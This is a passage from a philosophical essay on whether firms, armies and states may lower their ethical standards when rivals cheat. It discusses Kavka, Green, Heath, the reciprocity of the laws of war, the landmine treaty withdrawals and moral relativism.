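3. The firm's failure would seriously damage the vital interests of its owners or employees, because a corporation has no significant right to survive for its own sake.
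4. The interests at stake outweigh the harm to innocent bystanders and to competitors who obey the rule, together with the unfairness to those competitors.

Kavka thought Hobbes had overlooked the fourth restriction. In the lift, each gun endangers only the person holding the other one. If the lift is also full of children, it becomes highly debatable whether either rival may keep his gun raised. The harm a firm does should therefore fall mainly on other cheats. Kavka did not absolutely forbid harm to others, but he required the firm to weigh it, and he left the question of how much it should count to moral theory.

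A firm that copies rivals who cheat both harms its honest competitors and free-rides on their restraint. Some of those competitors may then start cheating too, until the rule benefits nobody. Kavka concluded that industry leaders have a special responsibility to obey rules strictly, since other firms are more likely to imitate them.

Kavka applied the restrictions to bribery. In his view, a manufacturer whose life's work depends on a foreign contract may pay a bribe if his rivals would certainly pay it, no law forbids it, and refusing would not reduce corruption. The bribe is much harder to justify if refusing might lead to an investigation that removed the corrupt officials. Carl Kotchian, the president of the aircraft maker Lockheed, used the first kind of argument to defend the company's bribes to Japanese officials, which it paid to sell its TriStar airliner. Kavka was doubtful, because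 the later exposure of the bribes led to several officials losing their posts, and Lockheed might have achieved something similar by refusing to pay and disclosing the demand.

Kavka's closest example to the contractor is Company X, which is considering deceptive advertising for a dangerous product because an unscrupulous competitor is taking its customers. Company X might survive without deceiving anyone, its employees might find other jobs, and legal action against the competitor might work. The advertising would also harm consumers and an honest competitor. None of these considerations is certain or decisive, but Kavka thought that together they made the deception wrong.

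The contractor is in much the same position. It can look for other work, and it can report its rivals to the hospital or the inspectors. The false records would also harm the safer bidder and the contractor's own workers, who may be unable to claim compensation for an injury the company never recorded. The contractor might answer that it is protecting those workers' jobs. That is a serious reason, but the same workers would be the main victims of the violation, so it would be fair to ask them first. It would be hard to know, though, whether workers afraid of losing their jobs had answered freely.

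### When everyone is doing it

Ronald Green's five conditions, in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?*, cover much of the same ground but give more weight to the example that a firm sets. In substance, he looked for the following:

1. Refusing to join in would cause unavoidable harm to you or to people who depend on you.
2. Joining in would not directly do others a harm out of proportion to the harm it avoids.
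3. Joining in would not encourage others to behave badly.
4. Refusing would not discourage others from behaving badly.
5. Refusing would unavoidably lead to greater harm to other people.

Green called these prima facie conditions, so meeting one doesn't settle the matter. The fifth is the most dangerous to apply alone. Green thought of it as the Judenrat condition, after the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe, whose leaders often argued that cooperating would keep the Germans from taking direct control and causing even more suffering. He considered the argument logically valid, but observed that its factual claims usually turned out to be tragically wrong.

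The third and fourth conditions go beyond an act's direct effects because Green also asked what a publicly known rule allowing the act would encourage. He applied this to Williams's story of Jim and the captives, where a known rule that people may accept offers like the captain's would invite others to make them. Green thought Williams had missed this. The same reasoning applies to a firm that gives in to extortion, and Green noted that refusing may also protect the firm from further demands.

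Richard De George objected in *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991) that people don't usually accept "everybody's doing it" as a justification for something otherwise immoral. Children try this excuse on their parents without success. When Abraham pleaded with God to spare Sodom, he argued that ten just men might live there, not that each sinner was only doing what the others did.

This objection is strong against anyone who thinks a practice becomes right by being common. It is weaker against Green, who would reject most appeals to common practice and whose conditions concern the effects of joining in or refusing. In his reply, *Everyone's Doing It*, Green (1991) referred to his reading of Kant's universal-law test as a metaphor drawn from legislation. That reading fits his third and fourth conditions, since people who want an exception must ask whether they would be willing to announce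 it to everyone as a rule.

The contractor clearly meets Green's first condition if losing the contract would ruin it, but not if it would only have a bad year. It has more trouble meeting the second, because its workers bear the harm directly, and still more trouble meeting the third. A public rule allowing firms to hide injuries whenever their rivals do would soon make every injury record in the industry worthless, and hospitals would no longer have a reason to reward safety. Whether the contractor meets the fourth depends largely on its standing. Few firms will follow the example of an obscure builder that reports honestly and loses, but a market leader that publishes its full record may embarrass others into doing the same.

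The contractor can't appeal to the fifth condition, because its sites are no safer than those of the two cheats, and a fourth bidder has safer sites than all three. If its sites were safer than its rivals', it could argue that losing the contract would put more workers in danger.

### Rivals and colleagues

Joseph Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), disagrees both with Carr and with the critics who often reply that the same morality applies everywhere. Competition between firms is supposed to be adversarial, while relations inside a firm depend on cooperation and trust. A petrol station owner can cut his prices to take customers from the station across the street without asking how he would like it if the other owner did the same to him. But a manager who undermined a colleague in the same spirit would be behaving badly.

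Heath explains competition as a prisoner's dilemma that society creates on purpose. If all runners train for four hours a day, the most talented usually wins, just as they would if no one trained, and all the runners have given up that time. But training improves their health and gives spectators better races. Similarly, sellers would be better off if none of them cut prices, but buyers benefit when they do. Competition also makes prices a better guide to what is scarce.

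These benefits determine what competitors may do. Steroids help a runner win just as training does, but they damage the runner's health and put pressure on everyone else to take them. In 1994, some paprika makers in Hungary were adding ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead, to improve the spice's colour. Buyers couldn't see the difference, and honest makers came under pressure to do the same. The government had to take all the country's paprika off the shelves.

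Heath drew five rules from this for dealings in the market. A firm should not profit from market failures, such as customers' ignorance or costs it can push onto outsiders. It should obey the spirit and letter of regulations even when cheating would pay, and it should not exploit loopholes. It should keep to these rules when its competitors don't, which he called taking the high road. It should not oppose reforms that would correct a market failure, as the oil industry did when it fought the ban on leaded petrol.

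Heath took the pressure on honest firms seriously. If one surgeon performs unnecessary operations, other surgeons are under no pressure to do the same, but a manager whose competitor cheats may lose to that competitor. Heath thought this pressure could excuse breaking the rules but never justify it. So he disagreed with Kavka and Green, who would sometimes permit it.

He also admitted that competition would probably prevent any company from following all his rules in the near future. This is a problem for his view, because if nearly every firm has an excuse most of the time, an ideal they all fail to meet may affect their conduct little more than permission to break the rules would.

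Heath's distinction is particularly relevant to the contractor because a false injury record deceives people inside and outside the firm. The contractor may bargain hard with the hospital and try to take its rivals' business, but it may not exploit the hospital's inability to see which injuries the record omits. It owes its workers even more, because they are its colleagues rather than its opponents.

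The distinction is less clear on a real building site, where many workers are employed by subcontractors. A subcontractor's roofer is outside the firm, and his employer's dealings with the contractor are market transactions. Yet it would be strange if the contractor were allowed to care less about the roofer falling than about its own bricklayer falling beside him. Heath's rule against pushing costs onto outsiders protects the roofer to some extent, since he bears the costs of an injury that the company hides, but it protects him for a different reason than the one that applies to the bricklayer.

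### How the verdicts change with the facts

All of these views, except perhaps Velasquez's, would count against the contractor hiding its injuries, but for different reasons. If the law did not require injury records, Carr would lose his main reason to object, while Kavka, Green and Heath would keep theirs because the workers and the safer bidder would suffer just as much.

Suppose instead that the hospital knows about the cheating and doubles every rate it receives. It correctly treats the two cheats' reported rate of two as four, but it treats the contractor's honest four as eight. This resembles the Italian tax system, and the contractor could say that it has to report a false rate to give the hospital an accurate picture of its sites. But the hospital would also treat the safer bidder's honest three as six, so by reporting two, the contractor would overtake a firm with fewer injuries.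 In Italy, as Kavka described it, corporations never reported their true profits, so there was hardly any honest firm to be treated unfairly in this way.

The case for hiding injuries is much stronger if the fourth bidder withdraws, the contractor will close without the contract, complaints to the hospital and inspectors have failed, and the contractor omits only minor cuts that leave the workers no worse off. Kavka would probably permit it then. Green might too, if he thought honest reporting had already collapsed so completely that one more false record would encourage nobody else to do the same. Heath would still call it wrong, though excusable. He would say the contractor should correct its records as soon as it can afford to, and must not oppose stricter inspections in the meantime, even if they would expose its false records.

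In the original case, a better option for the contractor is to ask the hospital to audit all four bidders. The audit would show that the contractor and the two cheats each have a rate of four and the fourth bidder has a rate of three, so the fourth bidder would win. The cheats have not taken this contract from the contractor, which would have lost it even if everyone had reported honestly. Hiding its injuries to win would therefore be an offensive violation, whatever the contractor called it.

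## Limits in war that hold even when the enemy ignores them

For a long time, armies kept the rules of war largely because they expected the enemy to keep them too, and they usually answered a violation with one of their own. During the twentieth century, states removed much of this reciprocity from treaty law. Treaties now forbid most countries to shell an enemy's markets, even if the enemy shelled theirs first.

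### From bargains to duties

The Hague Convention of 1907, which set rules for war on land, had a general participation clause under which the rules applied only between states that had joined, "and then only if all the belligerents are parties to the convention". A single small belligerent that had not ratified could therefore release every army in a large war from the rules. In the First World War, Serbia and Turkey were among the belligerents that had signed the convention but never ratified it. The clause spared states from fighting under rules that an enemy could ignore, but it made the rules least reliable in the biggest wars.

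A 1929 convention on prisoners of war dropped the clause that had released members from their obligations to one another if an outsider joined the war. It still promised nothing to the outsider's soldiers. The Soviet Union had not joined, and Germany used this as a reason to deny Soviet prisoners the convention's protection. Germany captured about 5.7 million Soviet soldiers, and some 3 million of them died, mostly from hunger, disease, cold or shooting. Wilhelm Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, protested in 1941 that older principles of law protected prisoners with or without a treaty. Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel dismissed this as a relic of chivalry, out of place in a war to destroy an ideology.

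Defence lawyers at Nuremberg argued that the general participation clause had made the Hague rules inapplicable. The tribunal answered that by 1939 all civilized nations recognized those rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

Article 1, which is common to all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, commits members to respect them "in all circumstances". Common Article 3 sets a minimum for civil wars. Each side must treat humanely anyone who is not fighting, including wounded and captured fighters, and may not murder, torture or humiliate them or take them hostage. A government must treat captured rebels this way even if the rebels kill their own prisoners. In 2006 the US Supreme Court applied Article 3 to the conflict with al-Qaeda, which had not signed the conventions and deliberately attacked civilians.

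If one party seriously violates an ordinary treaty, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets the others suspend or end it. For example, if a country stops admitting its neighbour's steel in violation of a trade treaty, the neighbour may stop admitting that country's timber. But paragraph 5 exempts provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, particularly bans on reprisals. A prisoner's right not to be tortured belongs to him, so he keeps it even if his government tortures someone else.

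In 2000, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in a case about the massacre of more than 100 Muslim villagers at Ahmići in Bosnia. They refused to accept as a defence that Muslim forces had committed similar crimes against Croats, and compared the development of the law to Kant's view of moral duty.

### Reprisals and their conditions

A belligerent reprisal is an act that would normally violate the law of war, but which a state commits to make an enemy stop its own violations. This is narrower than Kavka's defensive violation, because it isn't enough that the state wants to escape a disadvantage. Lawyers generally accept five conditions:

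1. The enemy has already committed a serious violation, and the aim is to make it obey the law again.
2. Milder measures, such as protests and warnings, have failed.
3. The response is in proportion to the violation.
4. The decision comes from the highest level of government.
5. The reprisal stops as soon as the enemy complies.

The shackling of prisoners in the Second World War shows how reprisals can go wrong. In August 1942, after the Allied raid on Dieppe, German troops found an Allied order to tie prisoners' hands. That October, Germany shackled nearly 1,400 British and Canadian prisoners. Britain and Canada shackled the same number of Germans, and Germany then shackled about three times as many. Britain and Canada stopped in December, but Germany continued until late 1943. Each government believed it was responding to the other's misconduct, but the prisoners it shackled had not tied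 anyone up.

The 1929 convention already prohibited reprisals against prisoners. The 1949 conventions extended the ban to the wounded, the shipwrecked and civilians under enemy control. Civilians in the enemy's own towns had no such protection until 1977, when Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions banned reprisal attacks on civilians. Under the protocol, an enemy's violations do not release a state from its duties to civilians.

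Some states joined with reservations. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that if an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, Britain could take measures that the protocol forbids, solely to make those attacks stop. It would give a formal warning first, and only the highest level of government could authorize the measures. Italy and Germany said more vaguely that they would respond to serious violations with all lawful means. The United States has never ratified the protocol.

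The best argument for Britain's reservation is that an enemy who expects no retaliation has less reason to stop. But the threat of retaliation works only against a government that cares about its own civilians. If the threat fails and Britain carries it out, the bombs will hit civilians who did not order the shelling.

### How much reciprocity remains

The legal scholar Sean Watts argues in *Reciprocity and the Law of War* that reciprocity has survived better than this history suggests. He thinks late twentieth-century treaties softened it but left it a critical part of the law. He distinguishes obligational reciprocity, which limits the law to conflicts between parties with parallel commitments, from observational reciprocity, which lets a party suspend the rules once the other side has broken them.

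The treaties contain evidence for this view. A member of the Geneva Conventions must apply them to a non-member only if the non-member accepts and applies them too, although Common Article 3 and customary law may still protect the non-member's people. Militia fighters qualify as prisoners of war only if their group follows the laws of war. And when states joined the 1925 protocol against poison gas, many reserved the right to use gas on an enemy that used it first.

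Fear of retaliation is probably a large part of why Germany and Britain never used gas on each other's troops in the Second World War. Reciprocity gave no protection to the millions of people Germany murdered with gas in its camps, because they had no army that could retaliate.

Peeler (2016), in *Expectations of Reciprocity in the Law of Armed Conflict*, writes that reciprocity can also be generous: a state may extend protections it does not owe, hoping that the enemy will do the same. In Vietnam, the United States decided to treat captured Viet Cong fighters as prisoners of war. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Bush administration officials argued that the Taliban and al-Qaeda had forfeited that status by ignoring the law. Peeler thinks that many disputes about whether a duty exists are really about whether to answer an enemy harshly or generously.

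In its 2005 study of customary law, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the Geneva Conventions, concluded that a party's duty to respect the law of war does not depend on whether the enemy respects it. Retaliation punishes people who did not break the law, and it tends to provoke more violations. But the committee admitted that it was hard to conclude that custom already banned reprisals against civilians in enemy territory, because a few states still claimed the right to carry them out.

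These positions conflict less than they appear to. Watts describes how states made the law and apply it, and he says his account is useful whatever role one thinks reciprocity should play. A state may spare prisoners mainly because it fears for its own captured soldiers, and still owe humane treatment to a prisoner whose government tortures people.

### Osiel on fairness and honour

The law professor Mark Osiel, in *The End of Reciprocity* (2009), asked whether al-Qaeda's contempt for the law of war released the United States from its duties towards al-Qaeda's leaders. He took seriously two arguments that it did. First, people who had to choose rules for war without knowing which side they would be on would be unlikely to accept rules that restricted them more than their enemy. Second, one-sided restraint creates moral hazard, in which people take more risks because they are protected from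 the consequences. A group that expects its opponent to spare its families risks less by going to war.

Some lawyers, including Michael Schmitt, deny that the law of war aims at a fair fight. Osiel (2009) replies in the chapter *Fairness in Terrorist War (1)* that Schmitt cites no authority for this, but grants that the text and drafting history of the Geneva Conventions never mention unfair advantage between the sides.

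If fairness between the sides settled the question, al-Qaeda's violations would permit American ones. Realists, who explain international politics through power, reach the same conclusion because they think only the threat of retaliation keeps armies in check. Osiel reports that historical research largely supports them on how armies behave, since restraint is almost never one-sided. Even mutual restraint requires enemies to accept modest retaliation as punishment rather than treat it as a new wrong. Germany did not accept retaliation this way in 1942, and nobody expected al-Qaeda to.

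Osiel therefore looked for a reason for restraint that would hold whatever the enemy did, and he found it in the few cases where armies had held back without getting anything in return. American military lawyers who wanted full adherence to the Geneva rules told Congress in 2006 that the issue was "who we are" and "what we stand for". During the American Revolution, George Washington claimed the right to retaliate for the deadly conditions in which Britain kept American prisoners. But he ordered his officers to treat 221 British soldiers taken at Princeton humanely, so that they could not complain of Americans "copying the brutal example of the British army".

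Honour can motivate restraint when fairness doesn't, because it doesn't depend on owing the enemy anything. A surgeon operates carefully even on a patient who has robbed him, because careful work is part of being a surgeon. Osiel thinks both soldiers and nations can see restraint as part of who they are.

Osiel also argues from self-interest. A country at war still has to deal with the countries that are not fighting, and it gains from their confidence in a shared system of law. He calls this diffuse reciprocity, since the benefit comes later and from many states, not immediately from the enemy. A powerful country with many allies can rely on this more easily than an isolated one that may not survive the war.

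The part about honour has attracted doubts. *Mark Osiel, The End of Reciprocity*, a review on the international law blog Opinio Juris, highly recommends the book but finds its treatment of the military lawyers too heroic. The argument from honour also gives the prisoner a strangely small part. Torture wrongs him above all, and would do so even if his torturers' army had no honour.

National character is also a weak basis for restraint, because it may not be what the lawyers hoped. Osiel cites a survey in which more than half of Americans found convincing the argument that, after the attacks of 2001, the country should not rule out any method of getting information. Professional honour is probably a stronger basis, since armies can train soldiers in it and punish those who violate it.

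### A democracy with one hand tied

In 1999, Israel's Supreme Court considered the complaint that legal limits hinder a country's defense. Interrogators from the country's security service had been shaking suspects violently, depriving them of sleep, and tying them to low, tilted chairs with sacks over their heads while loud music played. The government argued that these methods had prevented bombings. The court ruled that the service had no legal authority to use them.

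Aharon Barak, the court's president, wrote that a democracy must often "fight with one hand tied behind its back" but still has the upper hand. He believed the rule of law and individual liberty were part of the security Israel was defending and made the country stronger. He acknowledged that the ruling would not make it easier to deal with terrorism.

Barak's remark makes a moral claim, that a democracy must not use some methods even if its enemies do, and predicts that the democracy will do better in the end. The prediction is comforting but hard to test, and the court's ruling did not depend on it. The judges asked what the law authorized, and they would have had to give the same answer even if shaking suspects had been a very effective way to find bombs.

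The court said that an interrogator who used force to find a bomb that was about to explode might escape punishment by pleading necessity, a defence in Israeli criminal law. But the government could not use that defence to give interrogators general permission in advance. The defence has turned out to be fairly broad. In 2018 the court refused to order a criminal investigation of interrogators who had used force on Firas Tbeish, a member of Hamas, because it accepted that the defence applied.

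### Supreme emergency

Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, defended the main exception to the ban on killing civilians in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In what he called a supreme emergency, a state may deliberately attack civilians if defeat is imminent and would be far worse than losing an ordinary war. He thought Britain met both conditions after France fell in 1940, when it stood almost alone against the Nazis and could strike Germany only with bombers. The emergency ended once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and offered other ways to win it. Walzer therefore condemned the later raids on German cities, which caused most of the civilian deaths from the bombing and included the attack on Dresden in 1945.

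Walzer did not base this exception on reciprocity, even though Germany had bombed London and Coventry. An enemy that wants a border province does not create a supreme emergency, however brutally it fights. In his view, victims keep their rights even in an emergency, and leaders who override those rights do what they must but are still guilty of a wrong.

One objection is that an emergency doesn't make a method work. In August 1941 a British government report found that only one in three of the bombers whose crews claimed to have attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. The bombing could do little to save Britain during the period when Walzer's argument was strongest.

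It is also unclear why a state should have this permission if, as Walzer held, a person may not kill an innocent bystander to save his own life. Walzer answered that a political community is worth more than the sum of its members because it connects them to past and future generations. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that a stateless people or a rebel movement can value its community just as highly. If so, the exception would sometimes permit terrorism, which Walzer wanted to rule out.

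Sidgwick's worry about states judging their own cases also applies here. Leaders who are losing a war can easily persuade themselves that defeat would end civilization. Absolutists such as Elizabeth Anscombe avoid this danger by holding that deliberately killing innocent people is always murder. But they must then accept that if killing civilians had been the only way to stop a Nazi victory, Britain should have let the Nazis win.

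### Five states leave the landmine treaty

The most recent test of one-sided restraint is the ban on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them and can remain dangerous for decades. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 forbids members to use, make or keep them. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) notes that members accept the ban "under any circumstances" and may not make reservations, so none can keep an exception like Britain's. Russia, China and the United States never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, joined anyway between 2003 and 2012.

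All five have now left. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) dates the three Baltic notices to 27 June 2025, Finland's to 10 July and Poland's to 20 August. A withdrawal takes effect after six months or, if the state is then at war, when the war ends. Poland's was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026.

The treaty requires departing members to explain their reasons, and the five explanations differ. Finland's notice to the United Nations (2025) does not name Russia and refers only to a worse security situation and the need to prepare for a long, large-scale war. Latvia's notice (2025) and Estonia's (2025) cite the invasion of Ukraine and the need for freedom of action, and Estonia's calls withdrawal a "limited and proportionate response". Lithuania's notice (2025) mentions that Russia is outside the treaty, which Latvia's and Estonia's do not, and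 adds that Russia used mines extensively in Ukraine even though Ukraine was a member.

Poland's notice (2025) relies most directly on its rivals' conduct. In it, the government warned that hostile states might exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Two months earlier, Poland had told the other members that "effective disarmament cannot be one-sided". Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, made the same argument in public, saying that Estonia must not accept restrictions "that the adversary does not observe" (RBC-Ukraine, *Estonia notifies UN of withdrawal from Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025).

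But Russia was already outside the treaty when these states joined, so its absence can't explain why they left. They had come to think that a Russian invasion was more likely and that mines would be more useful against one. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a Swedish Defence Research Agency study of Finland's decision, lists several causes, including political changes in Finland and the United States, but gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the war in Ukraine. The withdrawals were therefore mainly for self-protection, with reciprocity as a supporting argument.

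Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, a brief for an Estonian research institute, explain that the five had a reason to leave while they were still at peace, because a member at war can't withdraw until the war is over. Ukraine was still a member when Russia invaded in 2022, so it can't withdraw yet. In its notice to the United Nations (2025), it said instead that it was suspending the treaty from 17 July 2025. It had argued that nobody could have foreseen such circumstances when it joined. Delval and Rogers find this argument hard to defend, because the treaty's purpose is to restrain the use of mines in war.

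Critics question the military benefit of mines and object to their human cost. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) calls the danger to civilians unnecessary. According to an analysis on ReliefWeb, mines may harm a country's own citizens more than its enemies, and civilians made up 85 per cent of recorded casualties in 2023. The military case is stronger than these critics suggest. Delval and Rogers describe how dense Russian minefields helped to blunt Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, and defenders can use mines to steer attackers towards their artillery.

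The casualty figure also comes from conflicts in which many fighters lay mines without fences or maps, whereas Lithuania has promised fences, warning signs, records and prompt clearance. These measures would reduce the danger, though shelling can destroy fences and a retreating army may lose its records.

By December 2026 the mine ban treaty had 162 members, and the states that had left were preparing to do what it forbids. *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026) criticizes the scale of the Finnish programme, which should be fully operational by the end of 2027. Poland has announced that it may make mines and lay them along its borders. Sweden remains a member and interprets the treaty strictly. According to *FOI says that Finland's mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026), this prevents Swedish troops from joining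 in planning or operations that involve Finnish mines, although both countries belong to NATO.

### Who would step on the mines

The five states have a better case than a government that bombs an enemy town in reprisal, mainly because they would lay the mines on their own land. The people in the town have no say in what the bombing government does. Mines in a Latvian forest would endanger invading soldiers and, later, Latvians, whose parliament voted to take the risk in return for protection against occupation.

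Russia's use of mines affects what Latvia owes Russian soldiers, because a soldier whose own army lays mines can hardly complain that it is unfair to meet one. But it doesn't change what Latvia owes a child who goes to pick mushrooms in a mined forest twenty years later. Only the protection the mines provide could justify the danger to her, and only if other weapons could not provide it. Latvia told the United Nations that nothing else could replace the mines. If it is wrong about that, Russia's use of mines does not justify putting her in danger.

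It also matters when mines are laid. Stored mines harm almost nobody, and Delval and Rogers report that the Baltic states plan to lay theirs only once fighting starts. The danger would then be imminent, as Walzer required, though mines aimed at soldiers need a much weaker justification than bombs aimed at civilians. Polish mines laid along the border in peacetime would be harder to justify, because they could injure migrants and local people when there was no invasion to stop.

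The withdrawals may also harm people far from Russia if they make other governments readier to use mines. Baltic and Polish voters cannot accept that risk on those people's behalf. The casualty figures so far show no sign of this effect. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, but the first withdrawals took effect only on 27 December of that year. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise to Myanmar and Syria.

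## Whether right and wrong are relative to context

The governments that left the mine ban treaty argued that their circumstances had changed, not that laying mines in a forest is wrong in Portugal and right in Latvia because the two countries hold different moral beliefs. People who defend a lower standard often say "it depends on the context" without making clear which kind of argument they mean. The phrase can express at least four claims, only one of which is moral relativism, the view that moral judgments are true or false only relative to the standards of a society or group.

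### Four meanings of "it depends"

The mildest claim is context-sensitivity, the view that one set of moral principles requires different acts in different circumstances. In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), the American philosopher Gilbert Harman imagines that Jack ought to pay George ten dollars and Mary has no such duty. The principle that people should pay their debts explains the difference, because Jack borrowed the money and Mary didn't. Customs can also change what a principle requires. Jack should drive on the left in England and Mary on the right in France, because both should use the side that law and custom designate. Kagan, in *Answering Moral Skepticism*, compares this variation to diet. Someone short of calcium should eat plenty of dairy and someone who is lactose intolerant should avoid it, yet there is a right answer for each person.

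A universal principle can also mention what other people do, so a rule can contain the clause "unless others do not comply" without being relativist. Carson's rule that negotiators may bluff only in self-defence, for example, applies to every negotiator in every country. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks you don't have to accept the significant disadvantage of telling the truth to a bluffer. Critics of such a rule have to show that the clause is a bad one, and supporters have to show why other people's conduct should matter to that rule.

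Another claim is that one principle can outweigh another. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that we have several basic, or "prima facie", duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, and that each holds unless a weightier one conflicts with it. Harman gives the example of someone who has promised to attend a board meeting but is the only living relative of a person whose funeral is at the same time. If the funeral matters more, the promise still has some moral weight, and the board deserves an apology. Similarly, rivals' bribes that threaten a firm's survival strengthen its reasons to protect its employees, but don't weaken its duty to the taxpayers who would pay for a bribe.

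The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that morality does not depend on principles at all, a view known as particularism. He thinks a fact that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. If I have borrowed a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you. But if I discover that you stole it from the library, Dancy thinks I have no reason at all to return it to you. Defenders of principles can reply that we should return things to whoever has a right to them, which covers both cases.

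A particularist can think that a rival's bribe matters in one tender and not in the next, and that no formula determines when it does. But particularists believe there is a right answer in each tender, whatever the bidders or their society think. In practice, a firm that judges every case afresh can easily deceive itself, and its rivals can't predict what it will do. The firm could adopt a fixed rule for these reasons even if Dancy is right about morality.

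Harman defines relativism as the view that two people can be subject to different moral demands even when no more basic demand applies to both and, given their situations, explains the difference. The debt and the driving rules don't fit this definition, because a shared principle explains each of them. A manager might say that paying an official is wrong at home but acceptable abroad. If her reason is that the payment abroad is a published fee that goes to the treasury, she is applying one principle to two situations. She is a relativist only if she thinks that the two countries' moral standards differ and that no deeper principle explains why each applies where it does.

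### Harman's implicit agreements

Harman defended relativism in his 1975 article *Moral Relativism Defended*, published in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015). He argued that morality arises from an implicit agreement, in which each member of a group intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others also intend to. Members don't need to have agreed formally or to remember agreeing, and the agreement lasts as long as they have these intentions.

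Harman limited his relativism to what he called inner judgments, such as that someone ought not to do something or that it was wrong of them to do it. Such judgments imply that the person has a reason to act differently and that the speaker shares that reason. Harman imagined a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who has learned since childhood to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. His assignment is to kill a bank manager called Bernard J. Ortcutt. We can call the employee a criminal, send the police after him and say that such killings are terrible. But Harman thought it would be a misuse of language to say that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, because our moral reasons are not reasons for him.

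This is hard to accept, and it depends on an assumption Harman acknowledged but did not defend, that a person's reasons come from their goals, desires and intentions. Kantians such as Korsgaard think that reason alone can give the killer a reason to spare Ortcutt. If they are right, the killer acts wrongly whatever he intends.

Harman's main evidence for an agreement was that most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them. For example, they think a surgeon may not cut up one patient to save five others with the organs. Harman explained this as the result of a bargain. Everyone gains from a rule against harming one another, but a strong duty to help would require the rich and strong to give much more than they got back, so they would accept only a weaker one.

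Under Harman's theory, a firm whose rival has no scruples about bribery can oppose the rival, report it and call it a crook, but cannot say that it ought not to bribe. The firm's own duties remain, because it still shares an agreement with its customers, its employees and other honest firms. Harman added that an agreement can limit how members treat outsiders and enemies. But if the rival's success leads enough firms to stop intending to bid fairly, the agreement among them ends. Harman's theory makes a kind of reciprocity condition the basis of morality, whereas Hobbes and Sidgwick used one to limit particular duties.

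The theory also allows unilateral restraint. Harman described pacifists who think it would be wrong for them to take part in killing but do not say it is wrong of soldiers to do so. He treated this as a morality with a single member. A firm could likewise refuse to bribe because of its own commitments, without claiming that its rivals have the same duty.

### Wong's more limited relativism

David Wong, another American philosopher, defends a more restricted view in his 2006 book *Natural Moralities*. He thinks more than one morality is true, but many are false. In his view, the purpose of morality is to let people cooperate and to help them live worthwhile lives, and human nature limits which codes can achieve this. One adequate code may give priority to individual rights and another to the bonds of family and community. But Wong thinks every adequate code must include some norm of reciprocity,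 since people who never got anything back for helping others would eventually stop. He also holds that a code may not use falsehoods to justify putting some people's interests below others'.

On this view, it matters why a rival is outside the agreement. If the rival gives jobs to its employees' children because its society values family loyalty very highly, it may be following an adequate morality that differs from ours. Wong thinks we should try to stay on constructive terms with people who disagree with us in this way. If the rival sells fake medicine, Wong can say much more against it than Harman could. No code that permits this would let people cooperate for long, so the rival cannot defend itself by appealing to its own code.

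Wong's view is easier to believe than Harman's, but he has to explain where his limits come from. If every adequate morality must help people cooperate and flourish, that requirement begins to look like a universal principle which different societies carry out differently. His view comes closer to context-sensitivity as the limits rule out more moralities.

### Disagreement and reform

One objection to relativism is that it makes moral disagreement disappear. Suppose one manager says that a payment is wrong and another says that it isn't. If the first means "wrong by my group's standards" and the second means "not wrong by mine", they may both be correct and haven't contradicted each other, though they think they have. Harman answered that people normally assume they are appealing to the same standards. If they find that they aren't, he thought they should stop saying simply that the payment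 is or isn't wrong. This explains why they argue, but it also means that some of the deepest moral arguments rest on a mistaken assumption that the two sides share standards.

Another objection is that a standard set by common practice can't condemn that practice. To discuss this, Harman imagined two societies in which everyone accepts hereditary slavery. In one, people also hold principles that count against slavery, but a myth that slaves are less than human hides the conflict. Once somebody exposes the myth, the society's own principles imply that the owners should free their slaves. In the other, no accepted principle counts against slavery. Harman thought we could still call that society unjust and say that slavery should not exist there, but we could not say that its owners were wrong to keep slaves.

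He doubted that a society of the second kind was likely, because treating people differently by birth is arbitrary, and people feel some pressure to make their attitudes coherent. But he conceded that habit and self-interest might be stronger. He added that slaves, unlike animals, can organise and threaten to rebel, which gives their owners a reason to reach a new agreement. So the weaker the victims are, the less likely the agreement is to protect them. This is a serious defect if the theory is meant to explain what people owe one another, though the theory may be a good account of how moral codes develop.

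The objection is weaker when people don't follow the standards they accept. If every bidder in an industry pays bribes but tells the public that the best bid wins, reformers can hold them to that claim. A rival's conduct is therefore poor evidence of a local standard. It may show only what the rival can get away with, and many local people may hate the practice but see no way to stop it.

### Donaldson and Dunfee on business abroad

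In a theory published in 1994 and expanded in 1999, the American business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee tried to respect local standards without becoming relativists. In *Can Hypernorms Be Justified?*, Scherer (2015) describes their theory as a hypothetical contract that all rational people would accept. The contract gives each community a "moral free space" to make its own rules for business. A local rule is binding only if most members accept it, members are free to object and to leave, and the rule is compatible with hypernorms, which are principles so basic that they are the standard for judging all other norms. Freeman and Harris (2009) see a tension between the certainty that hypernorms are supposed to provide and the influence that the theory gives to particular communities.

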